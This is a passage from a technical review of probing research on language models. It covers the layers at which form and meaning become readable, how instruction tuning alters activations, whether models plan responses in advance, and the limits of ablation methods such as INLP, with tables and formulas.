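The most consistent finding is that meaning is weak in the earliest layers. Paraphrases have dissimilar representations in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models, semantic roles and coreference appear late in BERT, and the sentiment of film reviews becomes readable only after the first layers in the nine models Jin and colleagues studied. These studies used different methods, so an artefact of any one method is unlikely to explain all the results. A plausible reason for the pattern is that these properties depend on combinations of words, and attention first has to combine information from those words. Hate speech may be an exception because a single word can be enough to identify it.

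Information about form also appears beyond the early layers. Syntactic similarity stays high throughout DeepSeek-V3, and probes most often detect syntax best in the middle layers but can still detect it at the last one. This is consistent with the nine-task study, because a task that passes 90% accuracy in the first layers can remain above 90% in all the others.

Other studies offer less support for the early position of the structural constraints themselves. Only Jawahar and colleagues, who tested surface features in BERT, measured anything like a word count or valid JSON. The best independent evidence that length is available early still comes from the counting experiments, which concern the length of a text, not whether it matches the length requested.

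## What does instruction tuning change across the layers?

Rocchetti and Ferrara probed only instruction-tuned models, so we can't tell from their results whether the ordering of the nine tasks comes from instruction tuning or was already there in the base models. Other researchers who compared base models with their tuned versions mostly found that tuning changes little about how a model processes its input, and more about the activations it uses to produce an answer.

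### Form and meaning in base models

At least some of the ordering doesn't depend on instruction tuning. BERT was not instruction-tuned, yet probes found parts of speech in earlier layers than semantic roles. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the number of characters in a line was easiest to read at layer 5.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for grammatical features of single words, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. The models included the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For English, the accuracy of linear probes averaged roughly 0.9 or more throughout the layers. These averages pool base and tuned models, but they are too high for the two to differ much. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, accuracy was already high in the earliest pretraining snapshots they probed.

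These are all properties of a text, but the probes in the nine-task study also had to detect whether a text matches a request. Tuning could matter more for detecting this match.

### Similarity to single-task models

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, looked for the layers where instruction tuning makes activations specific to a task. They tuned one copy of the base Llama 2 7B model on more than 60 datasets at once, covering tasks from translation to sentiment analysis, and a separate copy on each dataset alone. If the multi-task model's activations on translation prompts resemble those of a model tuned only on translation, the multi-task model presumably contains much of what the translation model learned.

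Comparing two models entry by entry would be misleading, because they can represent the same information along different directions. The researchers therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges a set of prompts relative to one another. For each model, one subtracts the average activation and then takes the dot product of every pair of activations. With $n$ prompts, this gives an $n \times n$ table $K$ of similarities. For models $A$ and $B$,

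$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_A K_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_A^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_B^2)}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator rescales the result so that identical tables give 1. Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them by a constant, does not change CKA. If each activation were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. For example, activations of −1, 0 and 1 in one model and −1, −1 and 2 in the other give $9/\sqrt{4 \times 36} = 0.75$.

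Zhao, Ziser and Cohen took their activations from the last token of the prompt, and divided the 32 layers of the multi-task model into three groups:

| Layers | Name | Similarity to the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | shared | lower than the base model's on many tasks |
| 10 to 15 | transition | high on all tasks |
| 16 to 32 | refinement | still high, but somewhat less so |

They interpret the low similarity in layers 1 to 9 as a sign that training on many tasks produces more general activations there. The difference in training length could also explain it. They trained the multi-task model for up to 100,000 steps and each specialist for at most 10,000, so the specialists may have stayed closer to the base model.

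The evidence for the transition is better because other measurements point to the same layers. Up to layer 9, the base and tuned models needed about the same number of dimensions to account for 99% of the variation in their activations, but from the transition layers onwards the tuned model needed more. In plots of the activations, task types also separated more clearly in the tuned model between layers 10 and 15.

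The base model's results are more relevant to the nine-task ordering. Its activations were already similar to the specialists' for sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, but not for translation, summarisation or reading comprehension. Training on sentiment alone therefore changed the activations relatively little, which suggests that the base model already represents most of what the task needs. It would be a bit surprising if tuning determined the layer at which sentiment can be read from the activations.

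The exact boundaries between the groups may not generalise. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen could not identify any transition layers on seven tasks they had left out of training. They also studied only one model and tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Full tuning might change the activations differently.

### Sample tokens and output tokens

Waldis and colleagues asked models to judge short texts, and analysed two groups of token positions separately. The sample tokens are the text to be judged, and the output tokens are the model's answer, "yes" or "no". Activations at the sample tokens mainly reflect how the model processes its input, while those at the output tokens reflect how it produces a response. (The researchers call this an approximation, because the upper layers at the sample tokens may already be preparing the answer.)

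They used five datasets, each with 5,000 samples:

| Dataset | What the model judges | Example, with the alternatives in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | grammar | The [patients/patient] care for Adam. |
| StereoSet | stereotypes | The [strong/weak] mover carried the couch to the truck. |
| oLMpics | coherent reasoning | It was [not/really] manly, it was really unmanly. |
| EWOK | world knowledge | Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's [parent/child]. |
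| ToM | what follows from a story | The banana is in the [green basket/red cupboard]. |

At each layer, a linear probe was trained to predict the correct judgement from activations averaged over either the sample tokens or the output tokens. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three kinds of prompt. One put the instruction before the sample, another put it after, and the third replaced the instruction with four solved examples.

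Putting the sample first is a useful comparison, because causal attention then keeps all information about the instruction out of the sample's activations. If knowing the task helped a model process the sample, probes on the sample tokens should do better when the instruction comes first. They hardly did:

| | Sample tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the most accurate probes | about 15 | about 17 |
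| Largest spread across the three prompts | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Correlation with the model's own accuracy | −0.15 | 0.62 |

The correlations in the last row are Kendall's τ, which here compares two rankings of the combinations of model, dataset and prompt. One ranking is by the accuracy of the probes, and the other is by how often the model answered correctly. Without ties, a τ of 0.62 means that the two rankings put 81% of all pairs in the same order. A τ of −0.15 means that they do so for about 43%, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance.

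Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model expresses information it has already extracted from the sample. The result for sample tokens supports this well. The high correlation for output tokens is weaker evidence, because the output token is the answer. If the activations come from the position that holds "yes" or "no", even the initial vector there identifies the model's answer. A probe that picked up only this would be exactly as accurate as the model, so the two accuracies would be correlated.

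Two of their other results fit this explanation. On individual samples, the output probes agreed with the model's answers most in the early layers. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", the models' accuracy fell by 20.9 points, but the probes' accuracy barely changed because a probe can learn either meaning from its training labels.

### Cutting off the instruction

Waldis and colleagues also tested the models with attention to the instruction blocked. When the instruction came first, blocking all later tokens from attending to it lowered the models' accuracy by 58 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the sample tokens and 3.0 points on the output tokens. Blocking only the sample tokens from attending to it lowered the models' accuracy by 4 points.

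The 58-point loss is weak evidence of how well the models can judge the samples. With the instruction intact, they were right about 66% of the time, so the loss leaves them at about 8%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give around 50%, a loss of only about 16 points. The models must therefore have largely stopped answering in the required format, which is unsurprising when they cannot see the request for it. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

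The 4-point loss is more informative because the answer position could still attend to the instruction and the format stayed intact. It suggests that models can do these tasks almost as well when they process the sample without information about what they will have to judge.

Giving the models an unrelated instruction had a similar effect to giving them none. When the researchers asked them whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times, probe accuracy for the original judgement fell by 10 points on the output tokens but only 2 on the sample tokens. The models still extracted most of the information about grammar or plausibility.

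### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Waldis and colleagues' comparison of base models with their tuned versions is the most relevant result on where the ordering comes from. The base and tuned models had nearly the same accuracy curves on the sample tokens in all five datasets. Tuning hardly changed accuracy in the lower layers, raised it slightly in the upper layers, and did not move the peak.

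Probes on the output tokens did substantially better in the tuned models than in the base models. The gains were largest for oLMpics, EWOK and ToM, and smaller for BLiMP and StereoSet. Some of the improvement may again come from the answer itself, because a base model is worse at answering "yes" or "no" as requested, so its output tokens are a poorer guide to the correct judgement.

The probes passed several validity checks, so faulty probes are unlikely to explain the stable curves. The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. The comparison supports a stable depth for grammar and several kinds of meaning, but none of its tasks concerns word count, JSON or the presence of a given word, so it doesn't test the early group in the nine-task study.

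### Larger models and different tasks

Probe accuracy peaked at higher layers in larger models. Waldis and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion. When they aligned the sample-token curves for Qwen2.5 by layer number, the different sizes had similar accuracies in the early layers and separated only later.

This may not conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that accuracy usually levels off earlier in larger models, because accuracy can level off and peak at different layers, and the two studies used different tasks.

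The researchers' measure of task information increased more with model size on the output tokens than on the sample tokens. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, it rose by 46% on the output tokens and 30% on the sample tokens. For OLMo 2, the increases were 30% and 20%. In Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the output-token curves were nearly flat across the layers. The smallest model in the nine-task study, Qwen2.5 0.5B, is in this size range, so its layer curves may be a poor guide to those of larger models.

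Waldis and colleagues also report a contrast between tasks that depend on the surface of a text, such as grammar, and tasks that need knowledge or reasoning. They measured how well the probes' predictions on individual samples matched the model's behaviour:

| Dataset | τ for sample tokens | τ for output tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| StereoSet | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
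| oLMpics | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| EWOK | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| ToM | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

What the probes found in the sample predicted the model's answer better for grammar than for any other task. Grammar performance also depended most on the instruction. When the sample tokens were prevented from attending to the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 13 points on BLiMP, the grammar task, changed little on oLMpics and EWOK, and rose by 6 points on ToM. Yet even on BLiMP, probe accuracy on the sample tokens fell by no more than 2 points.

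The evidence for this contrast comes largely from BLiMP, the only grammar dataset. The researchers group StereoSet with BLiMP, but recognising a stereotype depends on meaning. StereoSet's difference of 0.29 is also almost the same as the 0.32 for oLMpics. ToM doesn't fit the pattern, since neither kind of probe predicted the models' behaviour well.

### Do the middle or the late layers change most?

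Zhao, Ziser and Cohen write that instruction tuning causes the most significant changes in the middle layers. This seems hard to reconcile with the sample tokens, which are nearly unchanged. Other studies also place the largest changes near the output.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the last-token activations of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in each version, then measured how many of the ten the two versions shared. On ordinary web text, the versions were similar at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a benchmark with requirements such as word counts, keywords and formatting rules, the versions were much less similar in the later layers.

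These prompts resemble the structural and lexical requests in the nine-task study, so the similarity of the earlier layers is some evidence that tuning does not reorganise the early processing of such requests. Wolfram and Schein suggest that early layers do basic work such as parsing, which a model needs with or without tuning. They also note that the developers may have tuned only the later layers, in which case the result would be little evidence of what the early layers are for. A measure of overall similarity could also miss a change in the few directions that a probe uses.

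Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used CKA to compare base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged activations over all tokens in the text. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. When they tuned models themselves, the weights also changed most near the output.

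The largest weight changes are not necessarily the most useful. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) produced more than 1,000 tuned models from 12 base models. Weight changes again grew towards the output, but their size correlated most strongly with improved benchmark scores at about 60% of the depth. Similarly, when Zhao, Gong and colleagues tuned only a block of middle layers in OLMo 2 7B, the model scored 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they tuned all layers with the same method.

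The results are easier to compare by what each study measured and where:

| Measure | Token positions | Where tuning makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to single-task models | last token of the prompt | from layers 10 to 15 of 32 (31 to 47% of the depth) |
| Shared nearest neighbours | last token of the prompt | later layers, for instructions only |
| CKA between base and tuned versions | average over all tokens | mainly after layer 56 of 64 (88%) |
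| Number of dimensions the activations occupy | whole training texts | from about 60% |
| Probe accuracy | sample tokens | slightly, in the upper layers |
| Probe accuracy | output tokens | substantially |

Token position explains much of the disagreement. A model predicts the first token of its response at the last token of the prompt, so that token is more like Waldis and colleagues' output tokens than their sample tokens. A base model might continue the prompt there, while a tuned model begins an answer. Averaging over all tokens hides such a difference, because the last of 100 tokens contributes only 1% of the average.

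"Change" also means different things across the studies. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen's transition layers are where activations become task-specific between the lower and higher layers of the tuned model. The difference between the base and tuned models may well be larger at higher layers, where the base model's similarity to the specialists continued to fall while the tuned model's stayed fairly high.

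Finally, activations can change without affecting a particular probe. Tuning could add new information to the sample tokens' activations, or shift them all in the same direction, and a probe retrained for grammar would be just as accurate. Stable accuracy shows that grammatical information is as readable as before, but the model's processing may still have changed.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B by intervening on their activations rather than probing them. They gave each version pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and asked whether each statement was true. They copied one activation at a time from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, and measured how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE". The maps of which layers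 and positions influenced the answer were almost the same for the two versions, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven datasets.

The correlations are slightly inflated because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, and large areas of shared zeros raise a correlation. The biggest difference at any single point was between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, copying activations from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed. Tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones.

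### What this implies for the nine tasks

The response positions in the nine-task study don't fit neatly into either of Waldis and colleagues' groups. They come after the prompt, as output tokens do, but the models processed text that the researchers had collected in advance. For the topic or sentiment of a response, these positions are probably more like sample tokens. If so, topic and sentiment should appear at about the same depth in a base model as in its tuned version.

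The effect of tuning on the match between the response and the request is harder to predict. Waldis and colleagues' probes predicted whether a sample was acceptable, which doesn't depend on whether there is an instruction or where it is. A probe for "exactly 4 words" needs information from the prompt, and tuning might well strengthen the attention that brings this information to the response.

Repeating the nine-task experiment on base models would settle much of this. Base versions of all three models are publicly available, and the same prompts and responses would work for them. The researchers would also have to run the tuned models without chat templates, since the templates' special markers may mean little to a base model and could by themselves create a difference between the versions.

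Word exclusion would be the most interesting case to compare between instruction-tuned and base models. If instruction tuning makes a forbidden word unexpected and therefore easy to detect, probes should find violations in later layers or less accurately in the base models. If violations are just as easy to detect there, the mismatch between successes and failures in the data more likely explains why probes detect them in early layers.

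## Does the information appear before the response is written or during it?

The layer at which a probe can detect a property also depends on the token position it is trained on. Rocchetti and Ferrara tracked the accuracy of their best linear probes from the end of the prompt to the end of the response. The clearest contrast was at the start of the response, where accuracy rose sharply from near 0.5 at the connector positions. It then stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 throughout the body and peaked at the token that closes the response.

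They conclude that the models monitor whether a response meets the request while generating it, with little sign of planning beforehand. They suggest that the peak at the end may be a final check.

### Why the connector probes had to guess

The connector result would be the same however much the models planned. Attention is causal and the researchers supplied the responses, so the connector activations for a given prompt are identical whichever response follows. Any probe, linear or not, therefore makes the same prediction for the good response and the swapped one, so it can't classify both correctly.

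Let $w_x$ be the share of examples that use prompt $x$, and $p_x$ the share of those in which the response meets the request. The best a probe can do is to predict the more common label for each prompt:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_x w_x \max(p_x,\, 1-p_x)$$

If every prompt has as many successes as failures, a probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt scores exactly 0.5. This would be true even if Llama's activations already contained the whole sentence it was going to write, such as "The sky is blue.", because the label belongs to some other text, perhaps a 15-word sentence by Mistral.

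This is an inference from the design Rocchetti and Ferrara describe. They report a 50/50 balance but do not say outright that it holds for each prompt. If it did not, accuracy at the connector could exceed 0.5 because of the imbalance, which would not show planning.

We should expect accuracy to peak at the last token even if the model does no special processing there, such as a final check, because some of the evidence is missing until the response ends. If the request is for five words, a sixth word shows that the response has failed, but a response that is too short can't be identified until it stops. Similarly, a sentence that must include "dog" may still add it later, and a JSON object is incomplete until its last brace.

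High accuracy at the start of the body would be harder to explain for some tasks. The first two words of a sentence don't determine whether it will have 5 words or 20. If the length probes are already accurate there, the opening words may indicate the kind of text and therefore its likely length, which would be another shortcut in the data.

### The length so far and the length to come

Zhang and colleagues avoided the connector problem by probing for the length of responses that the model had written itself. They had Qwen2.5 7B respond to 100 prompts in Chinese and English that asked for between 128 and 512 words. They then fitted a linear regression at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the actual length, once using activations from the first generated token and once using activations from the last.

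At the last token, the length predictions were already good at layer 2. At the first token, their correlation with the actual length was negligible in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10. Information about length therefore appears at different depths in the same model, depending on whether the text has already been written.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, provide more evidence that the length so far is available early. They had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families summarise sentences, and trained a small nonlinear network to predict how many tokens the model had generated. They tested several points within each layer. These are the $R^2$ values for Llama 2 7B with a prompt that set no length:

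| Activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Residual stream after attention | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MLP output | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Residual stream after MLP | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

In the first column, the attention output of layer 1 predicts the count almost perfectly, but the prediction fails completely after the model adds that output to the initial vectors. The initial vectors differ from word to word, and this variation probably obscures the count until the MLP step. The answer therefore depends on where one measures, even within one layer. Rocchetti and Ferrara probed the attention and MLP outputs directly, which may partly explain why their length probes succeeded so early.

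Zhang and colleagues interpret the result at the first token as planning, which they describe as a high-level function that needs deeper layers. But their prompts stated a target length, so a probe could predict response length well by detecting the requested number, since a request for 500 words usually gets a longer response than a request for 150. Layer 10 may then be where the requested length becomes readable at the first response token, whether or not the model has planned anything.

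The same explanation would fit their comparison of training methods. Their method, which trains a model to meet length targets and to count the words in its text, gave the highest correlation at the first token. With this method, responses also missed the requested length by an average of 11%, down from 31%, on the benchmark that supplied the prompts. When a model follows length requests more closely, the requested length predicts the actual length better, so a probe that detects only the request also becomes more accurate.

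### Can a probe predict a response that does not exist yet?

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested for planning more broadly. They ran prompts through four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and let the model respond. They then trained MLP probes to predict six attributes of the response from the prompt activations alone:

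| Type | Attributes | Layers where the probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | number of tokens; number of reasoning steps | middle |
| Content | which animal appears in a story; which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning | late |
| Behaviour | whether the answer is correct; whether the model takes the factually right side on a claim | similar in all but the first few |

As in the nine-task study, structure comes before content. But the probes for length and number of steps were weak in the first layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined somewhat. That peak agrees with the later of the two depths for length in Qwen2.5 7B.

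Some prompts set a target length, but others, such as "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", do not. The probes also worked on datasets they were not trained on, though less accurately. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions.

However, a lot about a response can be predicted from the prompt, even if the model hasn't planned it. A question about ecosystems usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date. Xu, Yu and colleagues raised this objection in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (February 2026). They trained probes to predict how much reasoning Qwen3-32B and a specially trained Qwen2.5 7B would write for 12 kinds of problem. For most kinds, predictions based on the start of the reasoning were unreliable.

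Two kinds of problem seemed to be exceptions. One is to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and the other is to find the largest sum of a subsequence. In both, the model works through the list item by item, so the length of its reasoning is roughly proportional to the input length. The probes could therefore succeed by detecting the input length. In a third problem, determining whether a path connects two points, the amount of reasoning depends on the path instead of the input length, and the predictions were poor.

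Probes for the final answer also found little sign of long-range planning on such problems. In the even-or-odd task, the specially trained model's activations gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the model counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.97 after the last. On commonsense questions, the probes could predict the answer early to some extent, but less accurately than the model did when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a coarse "gist" rather than a precise plan.

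Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how much of the prediction such cues can explain. At the end of each prompt, they predicted how many tokens Llama 3.1 8B would use to solve a school mathematics problem:

| Prediction based on | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The median length, whatever the prompt | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Weighted word counts of the prompt | 52.0 |
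| Both length and word counts | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 42.3 |

The probe reduces the error by 16.4 tokens. Prompt length alone reduces it by 6.3, and all the surface features together reduce it by 8.2, half as much as the probe. The objection about input length is therefore only partly right, at least for this model and dataset. The remaining reduction isn't necessarily evidence of a plan, because the probe may detect how hard a problem is, and harder problems take longer to solve.

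Predictions from the prompt can't be perfect when the model samples its responses at random. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten solutions per problem and found that the length of each typically differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens. This is a milder form of the connector problem. The activations before all ten solutions are identical, so a probe can predict only what is typical for the prompt, not how a particular sample will differ.

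They also found that the estimate improves during writing. A probe on the current token predicted the remaining length with an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the original estimate minus the tokens already written. The probe beat this countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Some information about length is thus available before the response and more appears during it. (These probes used all layers at once, so the results don't locate the information at a particular depth.)

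Another result suggests that detecting a requested length differs from estimating an unspecified one. In two of the datasets, the prompts asked the model to count up or down to a given number, which fixes the response length. Probes trained on these datasets never beat a constant guess on ordinary questions in 22 attempts, while probes trained on ordinary questions did so on the counting prompts in 10 of 18 attempts. The probes for requests of 128 to 512 words may therefore depend on a different signal from probes for open-ended questions, although the failure to transfer could also come from training on such narrow data.

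### Rhymes and random samples

Rhyming poetry is a useful test because the rhyme constrains a specific later word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, about eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did much better than probes that looked eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than a baseline based on word frequencies.

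Here too the prompt supplies part of the answer, since few words rhyme with "fright" and fit the scene. Ma and Rui therefore compared the line break with the first token of the new line, where the same prompt is available. The line break's advantage grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was not clearly different from zero. All three models in the nine-task study are in this size range, so even a sound test that found no planning in them would say little about larger models. (Readable information is also not yet a plan in use. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break, the rhyme changed substantially only in Gemma 3 27B.)

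The layer at which future text becomes readable also varies between neighbouring tokens. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generate random samples separated by commas. At the commas, the activations predicted upcoming tokens from the early layers onwards. At the samples, the early and middle layers mainly reflected the current token, and only the later layers predicted what came next. The predictions became much better as the models generated more output, with $R^2$ rising to nearly 0.8 in Llama and almost 1.0 in Qwen.

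### Predicting success before the first word

The attributes so far describe a response without judging it. Heo and colleagues came closer to the question in the nine-task study by predicting whether a model's own response would follow an instruction. With familiar types of instruction and new tasks, their linear probes had these AUROC values at the earliest layer they tested:

| Position | AUROC, lowest to highest model |
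|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.74 to 0.88 |
| Middle of the response | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| End of the response | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The probes at the end of the prompt did far better than the connector probes in the nine-task study, as expected when the label belongs to the model's own response. But this result provides little evidence about depth, because the "early" layers were layer 14 of 32 and layer 16 of 40, and the information could have appeared at any layer before them. Probes on later layers usually did slightly worse.

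The dip in the middle is the opposite of the nine-task result, where accuracy was high throughout the body. Dong and colleagues found a similar dip for the choice of animal and for whether an answer was correct. They suggest that models outline a response, then focus on the next few words, and finally return to the overall goal. Their dip may have a simpler explanation. They reused probes trained at the end of the prompt, and the information may still have been present in the middle of the response in a form those probes could not detect.

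It is also surprising that, in Heo and colleagues' results, the end of the response is no better than the end of the prompt for predicting whether the model followed the instruction. By the end of the response, the model has processed every word, and a program could determine with certainty whether the text follows the instruction. If models routinely checked their finished text against the instruction, we would expect a much clearer signal. The peak in the nine-task study may be partly due to the failures it used, which are mostly responses to a different request and so easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

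The scores at the end of the prompt may also be high because the probes detect the type of instruction. Heo and colleagues combined five types, and models succeed more often on some types than others. Suppose that the success rates were 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, with equally many examples of each type. A probe that detected only the type of each example, and ranked the example by that type's success rate, would have an AUROC of 0.83. These rates are invented, but Phi-3, the model with the highest AUROC, did have a success rate of 100% on one type.

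This would also explain why the probes failed on new types of instruction, since knowing the type doesn't help predict success within a single type. There may have been little internal signal of future success to begin with, rather than a different signal for each type. Reporting AUROC separately for each familiar type would distinguish these explanations.

Heo and colleagues also examined what their probe's direction represents in two Llama 2 models. They changed 20 prompts in three ways, by making the task more familiar, making the instruction easier, or rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning. Of the three changes, rephrasing shifted the activations in the direction closest to the probe's. This suggests that the probe detects something about the prompt's wording, which may affect success without being a plan for the response.

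The ingredient probes in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* also used activations from the last prompt token, before the model wrote the recipe. The paper describes training Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, a rule that does not appear in the prompts. Always guessing the more common answer for each ingredient gives 77.4% accuracy.

| Layer | Linear probe | MLP probe |
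|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 | 68.4% | 78.4% |

The gain at layer 24 comes almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes. The paper acknowledges that the probe may only be detecting the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish would not contain soy sauce.

The reported rates make this explanation more likely. The successfully trained models left out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes, but in the probe data, garlic was missing from only 19% of recipes. Those recipes are very unlikely to have come from a model that followed the rule. The improvement from layer 8 to layer 24 therefore probably reflects which ingredients suit a dish, not whether the model is following the rule.

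A fair test of planning on the nine tasks would sample several responses to every prompt from each model and label them. Probes at the connector would then predict how often the model succeeds on each prompt. They would have to predict success better than the average success rate for the same request does, because a small model may well fail more often when asked for 20 words than for three, and a probe could learn this from the requested number alone. If the probes met this standard, comparing the layers at the connector with those in the body would show whether the nine tasks appear in the same order before the response as during it.

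## Does the model use the information at the layer where it can be read?

A probe may find information at layer 3 even if the model doesn't use it in later computation. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. They can remove information, add it, copy it in from another run, or block attention between positions, as Waldis and colleagues did with the instruction.

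The line-break experiment by Todd and colleagues gives some evidence of this kind for length, but their model was continuing text with a fixed line width, not following a request for a certain length.

### Removing a task's information

Rocchetti and Ferrara removed information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that also gave them the subspaces they compared. In round $i$, they scaled the new probe's weight vector to length 1, which gives $\hat{w}_i$, and subtracted from every activation its component in that direction, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w}_i)\,\hat{w}_i$. The old probe then gives every example the same score, so the next one has to use a different direction. They stopped when a new probe's test accuracy fell below 0.55. After $k$ rounds with directions at right angles to each other, a single matrix does all the removals at once:

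$$P_{\text{null}} = I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat{w}_i \hat{w}_i^{T}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

Rocchetti and Ferrara used these matrices to test whether one task depends on another. To see whether topic depends on sentiment, for example, they removed the sentiment subspace from the topic activations and ran the existing topic probe on what was left. They measured the damage as a share of the probe's original advantage over guessing:

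$$\text{NormDrop} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}} - 0.5}$$

If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the normalised drop is $0.20/0.40 = 0.5$, so the probe has lost half its advantage over the 0.50 baseline. A fall to 0.50 would give a normalised drop of 1.

The few dependencies differed between the models. In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes relied on information from several other tasks. In Llama, topic depended on sentiment and word exclusion, and in Qwen, register depended on various tasks.

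Some of this pattern may come from the measure. A loss of five points gives a normalised drop of 0.11 for a probe that starts at 0.95, but 0.25 for one that starts at 0.70. Topic's dependencies may look larger for this reason, because its probe is the least accurate. The number of removed directions also matters. If INLP needs 50 directions for one task and five for another, removing the 50 will probably reduce accuracy on the second task more than removing the five reduces it on the first.

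Removing the general probe's subspace hardly affected most of the specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as confirmation that the specialists don't need the information the general probe captures. The result is a bit surprising, because a general probe can also pick up signals that help with only one or two tasks, and INLP should remove those too. One possible reason is that the subspaces came from different layers, so INLP may not have removed the intended information in some cases.

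Rocchetti and Ferrara use "causal ablation" narrowly, to mean changing stored activations and measuring the effect on another probe. They did not run the rest of the model on the changed activations, so the experiment shows only that the two probes use overlapping directions. It can't show whether Llama would write worse sports news without its sentiment subspace.

### Removing a direction may not remove the information

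Even a large drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't mean that the information has gone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, demonstrated this by training a fresh probe after each removal. The study used small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. Each learned one of three tasks:

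| Task | What the network tracks |
|---|---|
| Parity | whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even |
| Permutations | the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements |
| Brackets | how many brackets are currently open |

Jiang trained four networks for each combination of architecture and task, 60 in all. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of them. For Mamba on parity, the probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

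Suppose a network stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can recover $y$ from the second coordinate without any loss. If the rest of the network also uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses, and if it uses the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the network needs the label, because the label was still available in the second coordinate.

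Jiang found that removing the probe's direction lowered the networks' accuracy on brackets by almost a third, although a refitted probe did as well as before. On parity and permutations, removing the direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%.

The nine-task ablation has the same weakness, since Rocchetti and Ferrara did not refit the target probe. Removing the sentiment subspace, for example, may make the topic probe fail while leaving topic just as readable along other directions. Refitting the topic probe on the changed activations would show whether this happens and would take very little computing.

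### Removing the whole subspace

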